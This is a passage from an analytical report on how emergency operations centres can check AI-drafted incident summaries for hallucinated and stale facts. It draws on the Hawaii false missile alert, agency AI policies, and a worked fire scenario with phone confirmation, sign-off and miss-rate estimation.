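At 08:05 a supervisor from the night shift phoned the incoming day shift to start an unannounced drill, pretending to be the military's Pacific Command. The supervisor played a recording that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also, by mistake, contained the sentence "this is not a drill". Three warning officers heard it on speakerphone. The officer at the alert terminal later wrote that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise, exercise, exercise". He sent a live alert at 08:07, though his colleagues had understood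 that it was a drill.

He had to click through a confirmation box, but the same box appeared for tests, and it did not show the message again. Someone who is mistaken on the first click will almost always make the same mistake on the second. The agency did not require him to consult a colleague or get a supervisor's approval. The day supervisor had misunderstood which shift the drill was for and was not there to supervise.

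In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee on the FCC's behalf that a second officer's sign-off would have prevented the alert, because only the sender believed the threat was real. This is convincing, even though the sender refused to speak to the FCC and investigators could not rule out that he knew it was a drill and picked the wrong template. A second officer could have stopped that mistake too. Hawaii's emergency management agency now requires two credentialed officers to sign in and validate every alert and test.

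The two-person rule would have stopped the alert because the other officers had heard a phrase that the sender missed. But all three were relying on the same recording. If the supervisor had played one without the word "exercise", a second officer would probably have believed it too, and the alert would have gone out with two approvals. A call to Pacific Command would have shown that there was no launch, whichever recording was played. Pacific Command already knew this when the agency's director contacted it at 08:10.

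The agency's correction shows that seeking a second opinion can cause delay. The phone alert correcting the first one went out at 08:45, 38 minutes after the false alarm. *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, found that the agency delayed the correction to consult FEMA, although its staff knew they did not need FEMA's permission. They left a message at 08:26 and got through at 08:30, so the consultation itself took only a few minutes. Staff then spent 14 minutes creating and sending the correction, for which they had no template.

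FEMA could advise on the type of message but could not have checked the facts. Its staff told the inspector general that they can't tell whether a local alert is a mistake, because they can't see local emergencies. An approver without independent information can check little more than spelling and format.

The FCC's final report, *Report and Recommendations, Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, January 13, 2018 False Alert* (2018), recommends that more than one credentialed person validate the content of missile alerts, other "high-impact alerts that affect a significant percentage of the population", and all tests. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error* (2018) lists this with other measures, such as keeping the phrase "This is Not a Drill" out of test messages. The FCC's recommendation still seems to be the most specific federal advice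 on a second approver. FEMA's *Best Practices for Alerting Authorities using Wireless Emergency Alerts* treats public warning as the responsibility and discretion of local officials, so each county decides how many people must approve a message.

Summit County's misfired evacuation alert shows a weakness in the FCC's threshold. The county meant the alert for 107 people, so it would not have counted as high-impact until it reached phones across northern Utah.

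### Two readers of the same old page

In the invented fire, both reviewers follow the procedure exactly. The first checks "Route 9 is closed" against the county's outdated 16:25 update and approves the line. The second doesn't know her decision, but he opens the same link and approves the line too.

Each reviewer's chance of missing a stale fact is close to 100 per cent, however careful they are. Suppose, for illustration, that an EOC's drafts contain 80 hallucinated facts and 20 stale ones over some months. Each reviewer misses one in eight of the hallucinated facts, independently of the other reviewers, and all of the stale ones. A caller who phones people who can see the road or the shelter catches 15 of the 20 stale facts.

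| Who checks | Hallucinated facts missed | Stale facts missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Two readers | About 1 | 20 | About 21 |
| Three readers | About 0 | 20 | About 20 |
| One reader and one caller | 10 | 5 | 15 |

Across all 100 errors, the two readers' misses correlate at 0.58, although neither reader influenced the other. The correlation comes entirely from their reading the same page. Adding a third reader helps almost not at all. Replacing the second reader with a caller helps more, even under the pessimistic assumption that the caller misses a quarter of the stale facts and all of the hallucinated ones.

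Another experiment in Skitka's report supports giving the approver a second source. Seventy students read about an aircraft whose computer indicated a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated a failure in the other. They learned how reliable each source was and made 18 choices about which engine to shut down. They averaged 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to 1 (always follow the computer), and mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Since students who had both readings in front of them did not dismiss the gauges, Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulations had probably failed to look at them. A paper exercise with stated reliabilities is easier than a real decision, but it suggests that a reviewer who hears from someone standing on a road that it is open will probably use that information.

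A call is an independent check only if the person who answers has separate knowledge. A highway department clerk may be reading the same feed as the EOC, and a shelter volunteer may look up the county web page. The caller should ask when the person last saw the road or the shelter, and use that time as the new as-of time. The caller should also ask "What is the status of Route 9?" rather than "Route 9 is still closed, isn't it?", to avoid suggesting the answer. A second nurse should calculate a dose before hearing the first nurse's result for the same reason.

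Phones can fail during an emergency. According to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018), a summary of the FCC's final report, saturated wireless networks kept key Hawaii officials from reaching each other, and calls from the public overwhelmed the agency's lines. Agency staff had access to government services that give emergency calls priority, but none reported using them. An EOC that relies on calls as its second check should make sure its night staff know how to use those services, and should treat a fact as unconfirmed if nobody answers.

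### Delay and the night shift

Every extra check delays the summary. If a second reader takes ten minutes, every fact is ten minutes older when the summary goes out, and the reader may have approved something that changed during the review. A call to confirm a fact also takes time, but it gives that fact a new as-of time. If a road crew confirms at 16:33 that Route 9 is open, the summary no longer depends on a record from 15:40 for that fact.

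The second person can also make calls while the first reads the draft. If the reading takes ten minutes and there are four calls of three minutes each, the pair finishes in 12 minutes, compared with 20 for two readings in sequence.

Whether a particular line is worth holding back depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how much harm that would do. Let $q$ be the chance that the line is wrong, $c$ the chance that the check catches the error, $H$ the harm of releasing it, and $k$ the harm from each minute of delay. The check is worth a delay of up to

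$$\frac{q\,c\,H}{k}$$

minutes. If 5 per cent of such lines are wrong, the check catches 80 per cent of the errors, and releasing one does as much harm as 300 minutes of delay, the limit is 12 minutes. For a new evacuation order, $k$ is very large, because people need the time to leave, so there may be time only for a colleague to glance at the zone number. For a line reporting that an order has ended, $H$ is large and $k$ is small, and the EOC can afford to wait for the official who lifted it to pick up the phone.

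Staffing is the harder constraint at night. The nursing review lists the lack of a second nurse among the main barriers to double-checking, along with workload and interruptions. A small EOC may have only one person awake at 03:00. A second person might spend only ten minutes an hour rereading a summary, but keeping that extra post filled around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time staff at 40 hours each, before leave and sickness. Covering only an eight-hour night shift takes 1.4 full-time staff.

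A rule that requires two signatures when only one person is on duty encourages workarounds. The night officer may wake a colleague who approves the draft from his phone without opening a source, and the record then shows a two-person review that added almost nothing. It is more useful for the officer to call the shelter, or for a dispatcher already on duty to radio the road crew and log the reply. If neither is possible, a lone reviewer who makes two calls about the lines that would be most dangerous if wrong will probably do more to catch a stale fact than a second reader would.

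## Agency practice and a full checking procedure

More than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have one full-time employee or none, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026, *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management*). Many of these agencies could not staff a two-person review even during the day, so one person with a telephone must be able to carry out any procedure for checking AI drafts.

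### What staff do now

Grist reports that most emergency management agencies do not permit their staff to use generative AI. Experts it cites believe that many staff use it anyway, but this is an impression rather than a measured figure.

Greenberg and Anderson heard something similar from practitioners. Their organisation, Aspen Digital, held workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 organisations between December 2025 and March 2026. Participants used language models for research, note-taking, summarising and planning incident response. Some had a model approved by their employer, while others, or their staff, used personal accounts. People who accept an invitation to discuss AI are probably keener on it than most, so we can't tell from these accounts how common either kind of use is.

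The unofficial users said they enter only public information, because they don't fully understand how the services store their data. This protects privacy but probably makes stale facts more likely. In the invented fire, the radio messages and phone calls were not public, so someone drafting a summary on a personal account would have relied heavily on the county's web page, which was wrong on all four matters. A ban can therefore lead staff to draft from older sources and leave no record that they used a model.

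Managers in the workshops worried that less experienced staff would miss a model's errors. Rob Dale, who runs emergency management in Ingham County, Michigan, told Grist that he would let a chatbot draft an alert but would want to control sending it. He has used AI only for practice alerts so far. Having a person control sending is sensible, but it doesn't specify what that person should check first.

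Small offices also have less access to AI. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND, cites a 2025 survey in which AI was the least available of eight technologies. Offices serving more than 500,000 residents were more than twice as likely to have it as those serving fewer than 50,000. So the offices with the fewest people to check a draft are probably also the least likely to have an approved tool that shows its sources.

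### What written rules require

The US Department of the Interior's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (McMaster, 2026) applies to all its staff and is not specific to emergencies. It requires "human oversight and review" of any AI output that goes into official documents. As best practice, it suggests asking the model for its references and "validating responses against independent sources".

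Review is therefore required, but checking an independent source is only recommended. Someone who reread the 16:30 draft about the invented fire and approved it would arguably have complied. Asking the model for its references would not have helped either, because it would have cited the county's web page.

The policy also suggests a note naming the AI tool and the month and year. That is enough for a memo, but a month and year are much too imprecise for an incident summary, and they show when the text was drafted rather than when the facts were current.

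JGPR's undated policy text for local governments is stricter about publication, barring staff from posting AI content without "human review, editing, fact-checking, and approval". Listing fact-checking separately from approval is better than requiring only a sign-off. For AI analysis of data, however, the instruction is to "verify and spot check all claims made", which could mean checking every claim or only a sample.

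Varone (2026) argues in *AI and the Integrity of Reports from Fire Departments and EMS Providers* that the facts in an incident report must come from the firefighter or medic who was on scene, and that this person must verify that the final text matches what they observed. His reason is that courts give weight to firsthand records made at the time.

An EOC can't fully follow this rule because its writers were not at the scene, but they can read a line back to the person who supplied it. They have to ask whether the line is true now. A deputy asked whether he saw Route 9 closed will truthfully answer yes even if the road has since reopened, and the stale line will stay in the draft.

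Some organisations describe how they check AI output. One jurisdiction in the Aspen Digital workshops uses a model to compare plans with set criteria and has an experienced planner validate the output. This works well for a plan because it doesn't change while the planner reads it. Barr and colleagues used AI for parts of their December 2025 summary report and state that their team "reviewed, edited, and approved" the final content. Readers can see from this who took responsibility, but not what the team checked the content against. In a situation report, the same statement would not show whether anyone had phoned a shelter to confirm its details.

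None of these requirements sets a limit on how old a source may be.

### What practitioners want and what vendors sell

*Emergency Operations Center of the Future Technology Exercises* (Betzsold, Otte and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory ran in spring 2025 in Nashua, New Hampshire; Boulder, Colorado; and Seattle. Emergency managers, firefighters, police, utility staff and others designed 13 imaginary tools, using cards that described what a technology could do and how people would see and control it. Nobody tested a working version. The exercises focused on mitigation, the long-term work of reducing harm from future disasters, partly because it gets less attention than other phases of emergency management. A mitigation planner may have weeks to check a flood map, so the exercises provide little evidence about checking a draft during a fire.

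They are a better guide to what staff want and fear. A Nashua group asked for a dashboard that would analyse the accuracy of data, flag anomalies and show gaps. The group worried that users might manipulate the dashboard's validation scores or pass on results without understanding how it had validated them. A Boulder group designed a shared store of risk information and wanted a person to verify its findings, but warned that slow verification would make it less useful. In Seattle, participants imagined software that fills in alerts from live data and leaves the final decision to people. They also foresaw staff relying on it too much and sending false alerts that nobody had vetted.

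Blice, Flott and colleagues (2025) combined interviews with emergency managers, case studies and published research in *An Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) as Related to Emergency Management*, a student project at Texas A&M University. Their initial questions covered useful applications, risks, the exposure of sensitive information, and false posts on social media, but not how to check an AI draft. They argue that tools restricted to vetted sources are more accurate than tools that search the open internet, but need frequent updates in fields where information changes quickly. The need for updates is the more important point for an EOC, because the county's web page was out of date even though it was an official source.

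Vendors offer plenty of software but little evidence that it is accurate. Jensen and colleagues found 1,179 AI products that could support emergency management. They did not rank or evaluate the products, and caution that it is "not yet known" how well language models suit emergency tasks. Fewer than 1 per cent of the products came with a claim of compliance with either of two leading AI governance standards. Those standards concern how an organisation manages AI, so compliance would not show how often a tool lists a reopened road as closed.

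About 78 per cent of the products stop working without a continuous internet connection, and disasters often cut connections. An EOC should therefore be able to do its checks with a printed list of phone numbers and a paper form that has a space for each as-of time. Many of the same products are among the 48 per cent that depend on files, prompts or other material that the user supplies at the time of use. These products can't take account of a hospital's call until someone types it in.

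### A human sign-off on every draft

Supporters of a simple sign-off can point out that agencies already approve human-written reports this way. A sign-off makes a named official responsible and needs no new software, and even a one-person agency can start immediately. People also catch errors, as cardiologists usually did with a medical model's hallucinations. More elaborate rules take time, and a late summary can also do harm.

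But a signature doesn't show what the signer checked. Skitka's students followed most of their aid's wrong instructions even though they could see the correct gauges, and the officer in Hawaii clicked through a confirmation box. Even a careful signer could have approved the four wrong sentences in the invented fire example, because they matched an official page.

The EOC should keep the sign-off because someone still has to decide whether to release the summary. It should also let the signer see who confirmed each dangerous line and when. A sign-off alone is enough for minor details such as the spelling of a councillor's name.

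### Keeping models away from fast-changing facts

Ordinary software can copy a road's status exactly, but a language model may write the old value even when it has the new one. Using software to insert the status prevents that error, which is better than relying on a tired reviewer to catch it.

Facts that have no feed, such as the shelter's move and the death in the invented fire, are harder to handle. A model could search the log and flag a 16:05 entry that seems to describe a move, for a person to confirm. A complete ban on models would leave a lone officer to read hundreds of messages herself.

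Restricting what the model writes is more practical. The model may point a person to a message about a fast-changing fact, but software copies the value into the summary from a record that a person or feed has supplied. The EOC still has to check the value's age, because a correctly copied value can be out of date.

### Letting software choose what people check

A reviewer who takes two minutes to check each line of a 40-line summary needs 80 minutes, by which time the first lines may be out of date. There is a good case for concentrating on a few risky lines instead. Zou and colleagues' tests on conversation summaries give some support for being selective, since repairing only the riskiest drafts worked better than repairing them all.

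People may stop reading the lines the software has passed, much as Skitka's students missed events that their aid did not flag. Software that sorts lines by whether a source supports them will also put the stale Route 9 closure in the safe group.

An EOC can avoid much of this problem by sorting facts by how serious an error would be. Staff can do that before a fire starts, and it doesn't depend on software detecting an error. They then confirm a casualty count by phone even if it passes every automatic check. The EOC should also check a random sample of the remaining lines to find out what the sorting misses.

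### Eight steps

The procedure in this table combines the useful parts of all three positions. "Tested" means researchers have measured a step's effect on people or models, though not in an EOC. "Borrowed" means the step comes from another field.

| Step | Who | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sort facts by consequence and speed of change | EOC manager, before the incident | Untested |
| 2. Attach a source, as-of time and expiry time | Log officer and software | Tested on language models: a stated expiry time helps large models, a bare date does little |
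| 3. Run the automatic checks | Software | Untested as a set |
| 4. Confirm high-consequence facts at the source | Caller | Borrowed from independent checks on hospital wards |
| 5. Sign off | EOC manager | Borrowed from medicine and aviation, with mixed results |
| 6. Release with as-of times shown | Log officer | Untested |
| 7. Recheck at expiry | Caller | Untested |
| 8. Correct every copy and log the error | Log officer | Correction untested; logging borrowed from hospitals |

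The first step produces a list that staff can keep on the wall:

- **Serious and fast-changing:** evacuation zones, roads out of them, shelter locations and casualty counts. Software copies the value, and a person confirms it at the source.
- **Serious and slow-changing:** the chemicals stored at a factory, for example. A person confirms the fact once per incident.
- **Minor and fast-changing:** the number of fire engines at the scene. Software copies the latest value, and nobody phones.
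- **Minor and slow-changing:** names and titles. The sign-off is enough.

The manager should also mark which direction of error is more dangerous. A statement that a road is open needs a confirming call more than a statement that it is closed, unless the road is an evacuation route. A statement that officials have lifted an evacuation order always needs a confirming call.

The automatic checks in the third step test whether the cited source supports the line, whether the fact has an as-of time, whether it has passed its age limit, and whether a later record covers the same matter.

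### The invented fire from 16:30 to 17:05

Suppose the EOC has a manager, a log officer and a caller, and has now connected its software to the highway department's feed. The age limits are 30 minutes for an open road, 60 for a shelter and 120 for casualties. At 16:30 the tool produces the draft with four wrong sentences, all linked to the county web page.

**From 16:30 to 16:32,** the log officer types up any calls still on paper. She finds the shelter manager's 16:05 call in the notebook but misses the sticky note with the hospital's call.

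**16:32 to 16:33.** The software blocks all four lines because the web page gives no as-of times. It then looks for the latest record on each matter and finds the 15:55 evacuation order. The county's alert is the official source for that order, so no call is needed. The manager approves the evacuation line and releases it at once, because people may need the time to leave.

**From 16:33 to 16:42**, the caller makes three three-minute calls. She checks the road first because wrongly reporting it as open could send someone into the fire. She asks each person for the current status and how they know it.

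| Matter | Draft | Latest record after the automatic checks | After the calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 9 | Closed | Open, 15:40 (past its limit) | Open, 16:35 (road crew) |
| Casualties | Three injured | Three injured, unconfirmed, 15:00 (within its limit) | Two injured, one dead, 16:38 (hospital) |
| Shelter | School | Fairgrounds, 16:05 (within its limit) | Fairgrounds, 16:41 (shelter manager) |
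| Zone 4 | Warning | Order, 15:55 | No call needed |

The casualty line shows why the calls should not depend on the software's flags. The count was within its age limit and no later record contradicted it, so the software would not have flagged it. The caller phoned the hospital only because the manager had put casualties on the call list before the fire.

**16:42 to 16:44.** The manager compares each line with its record, reads the summary once as a whole, and signs it. The log officer then releases it:

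> Zone 4 has an evacuation order issued at 15:55, according to the county alert. Route 9 was open at 16:35, according to the road crew. The shelter was at the fairgrounds as of 16:41, according to the shelter manager. Two people were injured and one was dead as of 16:38, according to the hospital.

If the shelter manager had not answered, the line would have read "at the fairgrounds when last confirmed, 16:05". The caller would have tried again after the release, because one unanswered call should not delay the rest of the release.

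The process takes 14 minutes. A lone officer could finish in about the same time, because the steps are done in sequence, but she would have no colleague to notice her mistakes, and every incoming call would delay her. Confirming three facts by phone takes nine of the 14 minutes. Nine facts would take 27, so she would have to start with the facts that could get someone killed if wrong and label the rest with the time each was last confirmed.

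**17:02 to 17:05.** The Route 9 line expires at 17:05, so the caller radios the crew at 17:02. They tell her that the fire has returned and that they closed the road at 16:58. The log officer sends a correction:

> Route 9 is closed as of 17:03 (road crew). The 16:44 summary listed it as open. This notice changes no other line.

The correction goes to everyone who received the summary. The log officer also updates the status board and asks the county to correct its web page and the highway department to correct its feed. She needs to keep a list of these copies from the moment the summary is released, since nobody will remember them all during a fire.

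For about seven minutes, from 16:58 until the correction went out, anyone who read the 16:44 summary could have driven towards a closed road. The recheck limited how long this error lasted, but only a message from the crew at 16:58 could have prevented it.

### Measuring the miss rate

The log should separate the 17:02 change from the errors in the 16:30 draft. "Route 9 is open" was true when the EOC released it, so the reviewers did not miss anything. The four wrong sentences in the draft count as errors caught before release. The automatic checks caught two, typing up the notebook caught one, and the call to the hospital caught one.

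For every draft, including the correct ones, an EOC should keep:

- the model's text, the released text and a copy of each source, because feeds overwrite old values
- the number of facts of each type
- each error that staff caught, its kind and the step that caught it
- each error that someone found after release, who found it and how long it had been out
- where the correct fact was at the time: in the records, on paper, or outside the EOC

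The log should start with the first draft. Participants in the Nashua exercise told Betzsold and colleagues that reviews after an incident usually lack information from its first 24 hours. They also feared that a leaked review would start a rush to assign blame, and that decision-makers would be less open if they were recorded. An EOC could reduce these fears by sharing only totals outside the team, but it should not promise secrecy, because McMaster warns Interior Department staff that prompts and AI output may be subject to public records requests.

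The miss rate is the share of all errors that reviewers fail to catch. A log alone will underestimate it, because it contains only the errors that someone noticed. To estimate the rest, a person who was not on shift can take a random sample of released facts and work out from the full records of the hospital, road crews and other sources whether each was true at release. Let $C$ be the number of errors caught before release, $R$ the number of facts released, $n$ the number sampled and $k$ the number of those that were wrong. Then

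$$\text{miss rate} \approx \frac{Rk/n}{C + Rk/n}.$$

Suppose an EOC catches 60 errors in a season and releases 3,000 facts, and outsiders report five errors. From the log alone, the miss rate appears to be 5 in 65, or 8 per cent. An auditor then checks 300 of the released facts and finds four wrong. At that rate, about 40 of the 3,000 are wrong, so the EOC missed about 40 of 100 errors, or 40 per cent.

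The estimate is rough because the sample contains only four errors, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 63 per cent. A small county may release too few facts in a year to get an estimate even that precise, so it would make sense for neighbouring counties to pool their logs. Planting errors in practice drafts can give a quicker but less realistic estimate. The EOC should also calculate separate rates for hallucinated and stale facts when it has enough data, because an average of 40 per cent could mean 10 per cent for one and 80 per cent for the other.

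The same log can show whether the age limits are right. Suppose staff rechecked 40 open roads after 30 minutes and found that six had closed, or 15 per cent. If roads close at a steady rate, and the EOC wants to be at least 98 per cent sure that a road it lists as open is still open, the limit should be

$$30 \times \frac{\ln 0.98}{\ln 0.85} \approx 3.7 \text{ minutes}.$$

The emergency operations center (EOC) can't phone every road crew every four minutes, so it should ask crews to radio as soon as a road closes. It should list roads as "open when last confirmed" and give the time of that confirmation.
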